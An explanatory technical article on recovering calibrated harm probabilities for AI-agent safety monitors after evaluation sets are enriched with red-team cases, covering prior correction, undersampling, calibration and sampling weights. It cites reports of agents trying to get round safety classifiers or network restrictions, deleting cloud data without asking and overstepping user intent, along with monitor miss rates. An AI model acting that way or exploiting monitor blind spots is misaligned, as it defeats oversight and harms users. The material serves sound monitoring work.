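# Recovering calibrated probabilities after red-team enrichment of evaluation sets

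## Why probabilities from an enriched test set are too high

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending requests to other services. Companies that run agents often use a monitor, a second model that reads each action and estimates the probability that it is harmful. Training and testing a monitor requires harmful actions, but real ones are rare, so evaluators build enriched sets, in which harmful cases are much more common than in deployment. They often do this by red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. Probabilities obtained from an enriched set are far too high for deployment, and anyone using them there has to convert them first.

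Suppose a coding agent takes a million actions a week, 100 of them harmful. Its deployment base rate (π), the share of cases in real use that are harmful, is 0.01%. The monitor's developers trained the monitor on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign actions and test it on sets with the same even split. The enriched share (ρ), the harmful share of the enriched set, is then 50%, so harmful actions are 5,000 times as common in the set as in real use.

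The figure of 100 per million is invented, but it is roughly the right size. Anthropic reported that monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts at illegitimate access, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. It gave the same ceiling for misbehaviour by the later Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that testers replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with the new model and got 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, a rate of 0.063%. These figures all count what a monitor flagged, so they don't measure the base rate directly.

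### Why evaluators enrich

A random sample of 2,000 actions from the example's traffic contains 0.2 harmful actions on average. The chance that it contains none is about 82% (0.9999 to the power 2,000), and evaluators can't use such a sample to measure how often a monitor catches harm. To collect 1,000 harmful actions by random sampling, they would have to label about ten million actions, which is all the actions the agent takes in ten weeks.

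Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* illustrates the shortage. It describes a monitor that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. The developers had 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted. The set is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label the attempt. The monitor let nine of the 52 actions through, a miss rate of 17% with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. With 1,000 cases and the same miss rate, the margin would be a little over two percentage points.

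Evaluators also enrich test sets to see how a system behaves in rare situations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the usual pre-release evaluation as a mix of synthetic, hand-written and real prompts that evaluators pick because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. OpenAI proposes supplementing this evaluation by replaying recent real conversations with the new model, but this method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

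Enrichment is sensible, and nearly everyone does it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of tools that detect attacks on agents or anomalies in their behaviour. In the test sets that also included normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share to test its effect.

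### Three ways to enrich a set

Selection by label is the simplest method. The evaluators keep all the cases they know are harmful and add a random sample of benign ones. Probabl's tutorial *Handling prevalence shift in imbalanced classification problems* simulates this for a rare disease. Out of three million people, it keeps all 10,471 who have the disease and draws three healthy people for each, which raises the share of disease from 0.35% to 25%. Since only the label affects the chance of selection, the classes become more or less common while the distribution of cases within each class stays the same. Statisticians call this label shift. It is the easy case, but it assumes that somebody found the harmful cases. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they could not include an overstep that nobody noticed.

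When traffic is unlabelled, evaluators can run a monitor over all of it and review what it flags as suspicious. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) used a model to re-grade sessions that a safety pipeline had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved each action by hand, and in 2.4% of those where the automatic monitor approved actions. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the shares among all sessions could be far lower. The comparison between the two modes carries over to all sessions only if the pipeline flags both modes in the same way.

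Selection by score also distorts the benign part of the test set, because the benign cases that get in are the ones that look harmful. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested raised an alarm on 11.8% of ordinary benign runs and on 38.7% of "hard negatives", the benign cases easiest to confuse with attacks. Selection by difficulty has a similar effect. OpenAI built one of the benchmarks in its GPT-6 Astra card around real conversations that earlier models had not handled well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

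The third way is to write or generate new attacks. Anthropic's developers tested their coding monitor on 1,000 generated attempts to smuggle data out, including uploads of sensitive files and passwords hidden in web addresses. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting misconduct before it happens, uses a language model to write an ethical and an unethical course of action for the same task, so half of its cases are harmful by design. Generated cases never belonged to the traffic, so they have no probability of being sampled from it.

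The harmful cases in an enriched set may also differ in kind from those in real traffic. Anthropic's monitor missed 5.7% of the generated smuggling attempts but 17% of the real oversteps. After outside testers attacked a later version with synthetic cases, Anthropic wrote that the 7% miss rate "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic". When enrichment changes the harm mix (the proportions of the different kinds of harm), the monitor's error rates change too. The arithmetic below assumes that the harm mix stays the same, and the probabilities are still badly wrong.

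### The same monitor on two sets

For a monitor that either raises an alarm or does not, recall is the share of harmful actions that trigger an alarm, the false-positive rate is the share of benign actions that trigger one, and precision is the share of alarms triggered by harmful actions. Suppose the monitor in the example has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Balanced test set | One week of deployment |
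|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Benign actions | 1,000 | 999,900 |
| Alarms on harmful actions (80%) | 800 | 80 |
| Alarms on benign actions (1%) | 10 | 9,999 |
| Precision | 98.8% | 0.8% |

Precision falls from 99% to under 1% even though the monitor responds to each action in the same way. The drop is easier to explain with odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of one half is odds of 1 to 1. An alarm is 80 times as likely on a harmful action as on a benign one (80% against 1%), so it multiplies the odds of harm by 80 in any set of actions. In the balanced set, the odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 80 to 1. In deployment, they start at 1 to 9,999 and end at 80 to 9,999, or about 1 to 125. The probability of harm given the evidence, called the posterior probability, depends on the starting odds as much as on the evidence.

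As a formula, with π for the base rate:

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

When π is very small, the share of alarms that are real is close to π × recall / false-positive rate, which shrinks towards zero along with π, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out. For half of its alarms to be real, the monitor in the example would need a false-positive rate of about 0.008%, or one false alarm per 12,500 benign actions. A test set with 1,000 benign actions is too small to show whether a monitor achieves that rate.

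The problem also appears when harm is much more common than this. *PreAct-Bench* gives an example with 100 user requests, eight of them malicious, and a detector that correctly classifies 90% of each class. It catches about seven of the eight and wrongly flags about nine of the other 92, so only 44% of its alarms are correct. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor gets right, does not reveal this problem. In the coding example, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the one that catches 80 harmful actions a week.

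### Ranking and probability

Enrichment by label does not change how actions are ranked, because an action gets the same score in a set of 2,000 as in a set of a million. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores above a randomly chosen benign one. Because it compares one action of each class at a time, it does not depend on how many of each the set contains.

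AUROC is a good measure of ranking but a poor guide to how likely an alarm is to be a real attack. A detector in the study by Abbasi and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.879. On the study's test pool, about half of which was attacks, its recall of 77% and false-positive rate of 19% give a precision of about 80%. At the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would fall to 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks, and to 0.4% if 0.1% were.

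A monitor is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that one in ten of the actions it scores at 10% is harmful. Suppose the example's monitor is perfectly calibrated on the balanced set and scores 100 actions there at 90%. Ninety of them are harmful and ten are benign. A week of deployment has a tenth as many harmful actions as the test set and about a thousand times as many benign ones, so the same score now covers nine harmful actions and 9,999 benign ones. Only 0.09% of the actions with that score are harmful. By the same calculation, a score of 50% corresponds to a 0.01% probability of harm, and 99% to about 1%. An action must score 99.99% before it is as likely to be harmful as benign. A rule that blocks anything above 50% would block every action that is even slightly more likely than average to be harmful.

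In Probabl's simulation, a model fitted to the enriched set ranked the full population as well as the true probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.7285 for both, but its log-loss, a penalty for wrong probabilities, was 0.268, compared with 0.022 for the true probabilities. Refitting the model on the same cases, with each class weighted to its share in the population, reduced the log-loss to 0.022. Without these weights, fitting the enriched set more closely would still have left the probabilities too high. Calibration is specific to a sample, as González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) note in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, and a classifier cannot in general be calibrated for two samples whose class shares differ.

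A score that depends on both how well a monitor ranks cases and what share of them are harmful can also mislead anyone choosing between monitors. *PreAct-Bench* reports F1, an average of precision and recall, on its balanced data, where the open model Gemma3-27B scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 (0.839 against 0.815). With 8% of cases harmful, Gemma's precision was 35% and GPT-5.4's was 100%, though GPT-5.4 missed more of the harmful cases (31% against 14%). Which monitor is better therefore depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case, and the F1 score on balanced data doesn't show this tradeoff.

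### The probability of one case and the overall rate

An engineer deciding whether to block an action needs the probability that this action is harmful, while a manager deciding whether to run the agent needs the overall rate of harm. A good answer to one question can be useless for the other. A monitor that gave every action a probability of 0.01% would be calibrated in the example, and its average would equal the true rate, but the engineer could not use it to choose which actions to block.

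The opposite mistake, which is more tempting, is to estimate the harm rate by counting the alarms of a monitor that ranks well. González and colleagues call this method "classify and count" and describe it as biased for any imperfect classifier. The example's monitor raises 10,079 alarms in a million actions, so counting them gives a harm rate of 1%, a hundred times the true rate. On the balanced set, the same method gives 40.5% when the true rate is 50%, so it can underestimate as well as overestimate.

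Probabilities that are calibrated for deployment average out to the overall rate, but converting scores from a balanced set into such probabilities requires that rate as an input. Representative traffic is the natural source for a separate estimate of it. OpenAI estimated rates from replayed conversations, and its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors close to tenfold. For behaviours whose frequency had changed markedly between models, these estimates were more accurate than those from deliberately challenging prompts.

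The method for converting individual scores depends on how the evaluators built the set. If they selected cases by label, they can use prior correction, which multiplies the odds of each score by the odds of harm in deployment divided by the odds of harm in the enriched set. If they selected cases by score, they can use sampling weights, which count each case in proportion to one divided by its probability of being selected from deployment data. This works as long as every case had some chance of being selected. If they generated attacks, they can use likelihood ratio weights, which count each case by its probability under deployment divided by its probability under the process that generated it.

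## Correcting for a changed share of harmful cases

When only the label decided which cases entered an enriched set, the set differs from deployment only in its share of harmful cases. If the scores are also calibrated on the enriched set, prior correction converts them into deployment probabilities by adding the same constant to the log-odds of every score. For the coding agent, that constant is −9.21.

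### What has to stay the same

Let x be everything the monitor sees about an action: the command, the files it touches, and the conversation before it. Label shift means that P(x | harmful) and P(x | benign) stay fixed while P(harmful) changes from ρ to π. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a disease that causes symptoms. In a pandemic more people have the disease, but it produces the same symptoms as before, so a diagnostic model built before the pandemic needs only a correction for how common the disease has become.

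They contrast label shift with covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but P(harmful | x) does not. Suppose many database administrators start using the coding agent. It now issues more deletion commands, and the overall rate of harm rises, but any given command in a given context is as likely to be harmful as before. The monitor's probabilities for single actions are still right, and correcting them for the higher overall rate would make them wrong. So whether a prior correction is justified depends on why the harm rate changed.

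The evaluators also have to select at random within each class. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the example of a study that compares all the liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of people who don't have liver cancer. The patients also differ from the others in having sought care, found a specialist and taken the right tests, so a model fitted to these data will partly predict who goes to hospital. A monitor has the same problem if the harmful actions in its data come from red-team sessions and the benign ones from customers, because it can learn to recognise the red team's test files. King and Zeng suggest taking the comparison group from people who had the same test and turned out to be healthy, but the results then hold only for the kind of people who get tested. Taking the benign actions from red-team sessions would likewise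 remove this difference between the classes, but the results would then describe red-team sessions and not customer traffic.

### The derivation

By Bayes' rule, seeing x multiplies the odds of harm by P(x | harmful) / P(x | benign), just as an alarm multiplied them by 80. Let s be the probability of harm given x in the enriched set and p the probability in deployment. Then

s/(1 − s) = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | benign)] × ρ/(1 − ρ)

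p/(1 − p) = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | benign)] × π/(1 − π)

Under label shift the bracket is the same in both lines. Dividing the second line by the first removes it:

p/(1 − p) = s/(1 − s) × [π/(1 − π)] / [ρ/(1 − ρ)]

Nobody has to know how likely a particular command is among harmful or benign actions, which would be very hard to estimate. Taking logarithms turns the multiplier into an offset:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(s/(1 − s)) + ln(π/(1 − π)) − ln(ρ/(1 − ρ))

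In the example, π is 0.0001 and ρ is 0.5. The odds of harm are 1 to 9,999 in deployment and 1 to 1 in the enriched set, so the multiplier is 1/9,999 and the offset is −9.21.

| Score on the enriched set | Its log-odds | Log-odds after the offset | Deployment probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | −9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | −7.01 | 0.0009 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | −2.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.00 | 0.5 |

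The correction factor is a ratio of odds, which is easy to confuse with a ratio of shares. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (Weiss and Provost, 2003) warns against this mistake with an example in which the ratio of the two classes is 1 to 5 in nature and 1 to 1 in training. The correct factor is 5, but dividing the shares (one half by one sixth) gives 3. For the coding agent, the share of harmful actions is 5,000 times as high in the enriched set as in deployment, but the odds are 9,999 times as high. Using 5,000 would turn a score of 0.9999 into 0.67 instead of 0.5.

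Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the same result as a formula for the probability itself. Rearranged slightly, it reads

p = π·s·(1 − ρ) / [π·s·(1 − ρ) + (1 − π)·(1 − s)·ρ]

Elkan points out that developers who don't yet know the base rate can reasonably train on an even split and apply the formula once they know it. If the share of harmful actions in the example doubled to 200 per million, the offset would change from −9.21 to −8.52, and a score of 0.999 would correspond to a 17% probability of harm instead of 9%, with no retraining. An error in π changes the odds by about the same factor.

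They can also leave the scores unchanged and move the threshold. If correct decisions incur no loss, Elkan's rule is to block an action when its probability of harm exceeds the loss from a needless block divided by the sum of the losses from a needless block and a missed harm. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a needless block, the threshold is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying these odds by 9,999 gives 101 to 1 on the enriched scale, so the monitor should block everything that scores above 0.9902.

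### More than two classes

Many monitors sort actions into several categories. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) gives the general form of the correction, which multiplies each category's score by the ratio of its deployment share to its training share, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one.

p(class k) = s(class k) × π(k)/ρ(k), divided by the sum of the same product over all classes

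Suppose the enriched set is 50% benign actions, 25% data theft and 25% destructive commands, while a million real actions include 20 thefts and 80 destructive commands. The monitor gives one action a 10% probability of being benign, 60% of being theft and 30% of being destructive. After the correction, the probabilities of theft and destruction are 0.024% and 0.048%. The monitor rated theft twice as likely as destruction, and the correction reverses this because destructive commands are four times as common as theft in real use. A single multiplier for "harmful" is therefore not enough when there are several kinds of harm, because the correction can change which kind looks most likely, although with only two classes a prior correction never changes the order in which actions rank.

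### When the evaluators threw away benign cases

A common way to balance a data set is undersampling: keep every harmful case and a random fraction β of the benign ones. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, describe how this warps the model's probabilities. A formula that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues published the same year undoes the warping. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, give it both as a probability and in log-odds:

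p = β·s / (β·s + 1 − s)

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(s/(1 − s)) + ln β

This is the prior correction again, with β as the multiplier. Ten weeks of the agent's traffic contain 1,000 harmful actions and 9,999,000 benign ones. If the developers keep all the harmful actions and 1,000 of the benign ones, β is 1/9,999 and its natural logarithm is −9.21.

The formula is convenient because the developers chose β and so know it exactly. But the correction restores the base rate recorded in the original data, so if reviewers missed half the harmful actions in those ten weeks, the corrected probabilities will be about half what they should be. A team whose red-teamers wrote the harmful actions can't use the formula, because it never had a full data set from which to discard benign cases. It has to supply π itself.

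### Shifting the intercept or weighting the classes

King and Zeng brought these methods to political science, where the rare event was war. Their data set had 303,814 entries, each a pair of countries in one year, and only 1,042 (0.34%) were at war. Collecting detailed data on every peaceful pair would have been a waste, since pairs such as Burkina Faso and St. Lucia have almost nothing to do with each other. King and Zeng showed that researchers could take all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, and still get valid estimates if they corrected for the selection. This could save up to 99% of the variable costs of data collection.

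Their model is logistic regression, in which the log-odds of the event equal a constant (the intercept) plus a weighted sum of the features. The researcher can correct the model during or after fitting.

A model fitted to the enriched data as usual can be corrected afterwards by keeping the feature weights and subtracting ln[((1 − π)/π) × (ρ/(1 − ρ))] from the intercept. In the example, the amount subtracted is 9.21, the same offset as before.

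To correct during fitting, the researcher weights each harmful case by π/ρ and each benign case by (1 − π)/(1 − ρ) in the objective function. In the example the weights are 0.0002 and 1.9998, so one benign action counts as much as 9,999 harmful ones. The fitted model then gives deployment probabilities without an offset.

If the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, both methods converge on the same answer as the data grow, but shifting the intercept needs less data because weighting wastes information. With weights as uneven as those in the example, a few benign actions that look suspicious can change the fit substantially.

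Weighting works better when the model has the wrong form. If a straight line is fitted to a curve, the best line depends on where most of the data lie. A weighted fit gives the line that best suits real traffic, whereas an unweighted fit gives the line that best suits a set in which half the actions are harmful, and moving that line down by 9.21 does not change its slope. King and Zeng therefore recommend that researchers shift the intercept if they are confident of their model's form and features, and use weighting otherwise. They add that the usual standard errors are badly wrong under weighting, so researchers should use a robust version.

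King and Zeng's preference for weighting may not carry over to a set as heavily enriched as the agent's. They describe the loss of precision as not large, but in their simulations, where about 2.8% of cases were events, they discarded at most 90% of the non-events, so one weight was at most ten times the other. For the agent's set the ratio is 9,999, and a developer who uses weights this unequal should at least check how much the fitted model changes when a few benign actions are left out.

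King and Zeng's paper is also known for a correction unrelated to enrichment. Logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events when it is fitted to few of them. Under the paper's rough formula for a simple case, the intercept is too low by about one divided by twice the number of events. That error is a negligible 0.005 with the agent's 100 harmful actions a week, but with five it would be 0.1, making the estimated odds about 10% too low. The formula gives no bias when the set is evenly split between harmful and harmless cases.

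### Why calibration comes before the offset

A change in the share of harmful cases adds the same constant to the log-odds of every action, so in logistic regression the offset changes only the intercept. If the model's form is right, shifting the intercept gives the same model that a large sample of deployment data would have given. The average prediction of a fitted logistic regression equals the share of harmful cases in its training data, so ρ is the correct share to remove.

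King and Zeng note that the same subtraction applies to a neural network with a logistic output, which also has a constant in its last layer. The correction assumes that the network outputs the true probability of harm in the enriched set. Elkan stresses that the theorem is about true probabilities, however a model may estimate them. Networks tend to be overconfident because they overfit their training data, and subtracting the correct offset does not remove that error.

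The share of harmful cases implied by a network's scores may also differ from the share in its training labels. Sipka and colleagues tested this with image classifiers trained on data where some classes were much more common than others, then applied to data where all classes were equally common. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, accuracy was 25.1% without correction, 28.0% after correcting with the label counts, and 33.0% after correcting with the network's own average predictions on its training set. On ImageNet, another image collection, the two corrections did equally well before the researchers recalibrated the network, and the average predictions did better afterwards. Both corrections beat retraining the network on data sampled to match the new shares, though they ran the retraining only once per data set. They measured accuracy and not calibration, so the results show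 that a network's implied shares can be far from the label counts, but not how good the corrected probabilities are.

The difficulty is clearer when a developer prompts a general-purpose language model to estimate how likely an action is to be harmful. Such a model has no training share of harmful actions that anyone could look up, so there is no ρ to remove.

Calibrating on the enriched set solves both problems. The developer takes enriched cases that the monitor did not train on and fits a small logistic regression that predicts the label from the log-odds of the score:

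ln(s′/(1 − s′)) = a + c × ln(s/(1 − s))

c will be below 1 if the monitor is overconfident, and a will be negative if its scores are too high overall. The new scores s′ average to the harmful share of the calibration cases, so the developer knows which ρ to use, even for a prompted model.

The rescaling has to come before the offset because c multiplies whatever is already in the log-odds. If c is 0.8, a developer who adds the offset first shrinks it from −9.21 to −7.37, which makes the odds of harm 6.3 times too high for every action. The calibration also has to be good for scores close to 1, because the offset magnifies small errors there.

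The small regression should use the log-odds of the score. Platt scaling, a popular calibration method, originally used the raw score. Phelps and colleagues prove that this version can't repair a model that fits its undersampled data perfectly, because the repair is a constant shift in log-odds, which a linear function of the raw score can't produce.

They also simulated the effect of skipping calibration, using data with known true probabilities. In one series, 2.1% of cases were positive and undersampling had made the training data roughly even. When the model's scores were perfect, the undersampling formula recovered the true probabilities exactly. When the scores were too close to 0 and 1, the root-mean-square error after the formula was 5.7 percentage points, more than twice the average probability. The best learned calibration reduced it to 0.12 points. When the scores were too close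 to the middle, the error was 1.3 points with the formula and 0.02 with the best learned method. Random noise did less damage, with an error of 0.54 points for the formula and 0.51 for the best alternative. Systematic over- or underconfidence is therefore the main thing to look for before applying the offset.

Phelps and colleagues fitted their calibrations to between 100,000 and a million cases at the natural base rate. A random 100,000 of the agent's actions would contain about ten harmful ones, far too few to fit a calibration, so the monitor's developers have to calibrate on enriched cases and add the offset afterwards. Under label shift, this gives the same result as calibrating at the natural base rate, because the log-odds at the two rates differ only by a constant.

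The same three researchers found that the offset alone can fail on real data. In *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024), they predicted wildfires in a region of Alberta with random forests, which average the votes of hundreds of decision trees. Only 0.06% of the training cases were fires. They kept between 1% and 10% of the cases without fires, applied the offset, and added up the corrected probabilities to get an expected number of fires. A working correction would give similar totals whatever the sampling rate and forest settings, but the largest total was more than 40% above the smallest. In simulated data, two forests had almost the same average prediction before the correction, but their averages differed by 4.9% after it.

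Part of the cause is a bias in the trees themselves. *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class* (2025) derives a condition under which trees grown until they make no training errors overestimate the rare class, although researchers had usually described decision trees as biased towards the common one. The condition held in every configuration that the paper simulated. Phelps and colleagues conclude that the formula alone is not enough for tree-based models, which need a calibration method that can learn the pattern of their errors.

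### What class balancing does to a model

Developers often balance their training data both because rare cases are hard to find and because they hope balancing will improve the model. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested whether balancing improves logistic regression models. They compared training on the original data with three ways of balancing it: discarding common cases at random, duplicating rare ones, and SMOTE, which creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones.

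The simulation covered 24 scenarios. The training set had 2,500 or 5,000 cases, the model had between 3 and 24 features, and the event occurred in 30%, 10% or 1% of cases. Each scenario had 2,000 training sets, and every model was tested on 100,000 new cases. Balancing did not improve discrimination, the ability to rank events above non-events. No balanced model had a higher median AUROC than the model trained on the original data in any scenario. Models trained after discarding cases often did worse, especially when events were rare and there were many features.

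Balancing the training data badly damaged calibration, which the researchers measured as the constant that would have to be added to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average. For models trained on the original data, the medians were between −0.05 and 0.03. After balancing, they were −4.5 or lower when 1% of cases were events, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −0.7 or lower at 30%. The prior correction for an even training set predicts −4.6, −2.2 and −0.8, so nearly all of the damage is the shift the formula describes. Re-estimating the intercept on the original data brought the medians back to between −0.07 and 0.03.

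Models trained with SMOTE, and to a lesser extent with duplicated cases, also gave probabilities that were too extreme, which shifting the intercept can't correct. With 1% events, 2,500 cases and 24 features, discarding cases left about 25 events and 25 non-events, and ordinary logistic regression often failed to converge.

The researchers also built models to diagnose ovarian cancer from the records of 3,369 women, 20% of whom had malignant tumours. With a threshold of 50%, the model trained on the original data caught only 31% of the cancers. The balanced models caught about 70%, but so did the original model when the researchers lowered its threshold to 19%, the share of cancers in the training data. The balanced models' probabilities were also inflated. For doctors who refer patients above a risk threshold of 30% or higher, using those probabilities without correction would have been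 worse than referring nobody.

In *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, Zeng, Yusufujiang and colleagues (2026) report similar results for stroke patients at two Chinese hospitals. They trained eight kinds of model at one hospital, with and without SMOTE, and tested them at the other. Most patients arrived late (81% and 83% at the two hospitals), so balancing made late arrival rarer in the training data and the predicted risks too low. For logistic regression, the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) was 0.122 without SMOTE and 0.180 with it. Recalibration on the second hospital's data reduced the latter to 0.123. With the researchers' selected set of features, all eight models had better Brier scores without SMOTE. Ranking, measured by AUROC, was better without SMOTE for five models and better with it for three. Van den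 Goorbergh and colleagues' finding that balancing doesn't help discrimination may therefore not hold for every kind of model. Their study tested only logistic regression, and no event rarer than 1%.

These results don't count against red-teaming, because a team that enriches an evaluation set by finding harmful actions adds information it didn't have. In both studies the researchers already had labelled data at the natural rate, and they balanced it by discarding some cases or adding copies and interpolations of others. Weiss and Provost studied a situation closer to red-teaming, in which a developer can afford a fixed number of training cases and has to choose how many of each class to buy. Across 26 data sets, decision trees trained on an even split generally ranked cases well. Correcting the trees' probabilities for the changed shares cut their error rate by a relative 10.6% and raised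 it on only one data set.

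## Weighting cases by their chance of selection

When nobody has labelled the traffic, evaluators can review many of the actions a filter flags and a few of those it doesn't. A prior correction doesn't suit such a set, but if the evaluators know each action's chance of selection, they can undo the enrichment by giving each action a sampling weight of one divided by that chance.

### The estimate

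Let q_i be the probability that action i enters the labelled set, and let y_i be 1 if the action is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the number of harmful actions in the traffic is

estimated number = sum of y_i / q_i over the labelled actions

A harmful action adds 1/q_i to the sum with probability q_i and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds 1 on average. Over repeated samples, the estimate therefore averages to the true number of harmful actions. A poor filter makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every harmful action has some chance of selection.

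Dividing the estimate by the number of actions in the logs gives the harm rate. Evaluators who don't know that number, or who know the weights only up to a constant factor, can use the ratio form:

estimated rate = (sum of y_i / q_i) / (sum of 1 / q_i)

The ratio has a slight bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. Some systems instead make n separate draws, each picking action i with probability p_i, so the same action can be drawn more than once. The average of y_i / p_i over the draws is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimate of the number. When repeats are rare, q_i is close to n × p_i and the two estimates nearly agree.

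*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) uses such weights to estimate how common security flaws are in skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for AI agents. Only 11.5% of the 31,132 skills contained scripts, but the researchers raised this share to 40% in their sample to get enough flaws in code. Each skill with scripts got a weight of 0.29 (0.115/0.40), and each skill without them a weight of 1.48. A further weight adjusted for the marketplace the skill came from. Weighting lowered the estimated share of vulnerable skills from 38.7% to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that an automated detector found in the whole collection.

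If cases are selected in stages, the probabilities multiply. *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the self-driving car company Waymo samples stretches of logged driving, simulates them with new software, and then samples the suspicious events for human review. If a stretch has a 1 in 100 chance of being simulated and an event in it then has a 1 in 5 chance of being reviewed, the event has a weight of 500. An AI developer that replays logged sessions with a new model and reviews some of the results can calculate its weights in the same way.

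### One harmful action among the unflagged

The monitor in the running example flags about 10,000 of the week's million actions and catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones. Suppose the evaluators label 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged actions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Harmful actions (unknown to the evaluators) | 80 | 20 |
| Labelled | 1,000 | 1,000 |
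| Weight | 10 | 990 |
| Harmful actions found | 8 | 0 or 1 |
| Estimated harmful actions | 80 | 0 or 990 |

In about 98% of samples, the evaluators find no harmful actions among the unflagged ones and estimate a total of 80. In almost all the rest, they find one, and the estimate jumps to 1,070. The estimates average out to the true total of 100 over many samples because the occasional estimate that is ten times too high offsets the many that are a little too low.

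If the evaluators select each action independently, each harmful action adds its weight minus one to the variance of the estimate. The 80 flagged harmful actions add 9 each and the 20 unflagged ones add 989 each, for a total of 20,500. The unflagged ones account for 96% of this variance. The standard error is the square root of the total, 143, which is larger than the number of harmful actions, 100. A random sample of 2,000 actions would have had a standard error of 223.

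Waymo met the same problem in practice. Its reviewers confirmed 38 events in one category, all with fairly small weights, and a single event with a large weight in another. As Chen and colleagues report, that one event raised the estimated rate from 231 to 385 and the upper end of the 90% interval from 472 to 2,060. (They rescaled the figures for confidentiality.)

The effective sample size is the usual summary of uneven weights. Kish's formula approximates it as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. For the 2,000 labelled actions, this gives 1,020. That figure is about right for estimating a quantity unrelated to the weights, such as the average length of a command. It is too low for counting harmful actions, because most of them have small weights. A random sample would need about 4,850 labels to match the standard error of 143. But for questions about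 the harmful actions themselves, such as their harm mix, 1,020 can be far too high. If the evaluators find eight harmful actions with weight 10 and one with weight 990, the formula applied to those nine gives an effective sample size of 1.2.

Finding no harm among the unflagged actions is also misleading. A normal 95% interval calculated from that sample runs from about 27 to 133, but it includes no uncertainty about the unflagged actions because their sample variance is zero. Yet zero out of 1,000 is compatible with a harm rate of up to 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 harmful actions. If there were 500, the evaluators would still find none of them 60% of the time. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, found this problem in a simulation based on YouTube's method for measuring videos that break its rules. When a sample of 1,000 contained no violations from the low-risk group, the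 standard error was on average 40% too small.

Chen and colleagues' interval allows for an event that the sample missed. They multiply the weight of each event found by a random number with mean 1, add up the products, and repeat this many times to get a range. For the upper limit, they also include one imaginary event, whose weight the analyst has to choose. With eight harmful actions of weight 10 and an imaginary one of weight 990, the agent's 90% interval is about 40 to 3,050. Chen and colleagues consider the largest possible weight too cautious for most uses and recommend a smaller one, which they estimate by assuming a relationship between an event's chance of selection and its chance of being real. When selection in their simulations favoured events likely to be real much more strongly than they had assumed, the 90% intervals missed the true rate more than 35% of the time at some small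 sample sizes.

### Where to spend the labels

Suppose a group contains N actions, D of which are harmful, and evaluators label n of the N actions. The group adds roughly D × N / n to the variance. For a fixed total number of labels, the sum over all groups is smallest when n is proportional to the square root of D × N. The chance of selection, n/N, is then proportional to the square root of the group's harm rate, D/N. Liu derives the same rule for YouTube, using classifier scores to define the groups.

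In the example, a flagged action is 396 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one, so under the square-root rule it should be about 20 times as likely to be selected. Labeling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged actions made it 99 times as likely. Under the rule, the evaluators would label 335 flagged and 1,665 unflagged actions, and the standard error would fall from 143 to 119. Most of the labels would go to unflagged actions, even though almost none of these are harmful, because nearly all the variance comes from the harmful actions that the monitor missed, and labeling more unflagged actions reduces the weight of each one found.

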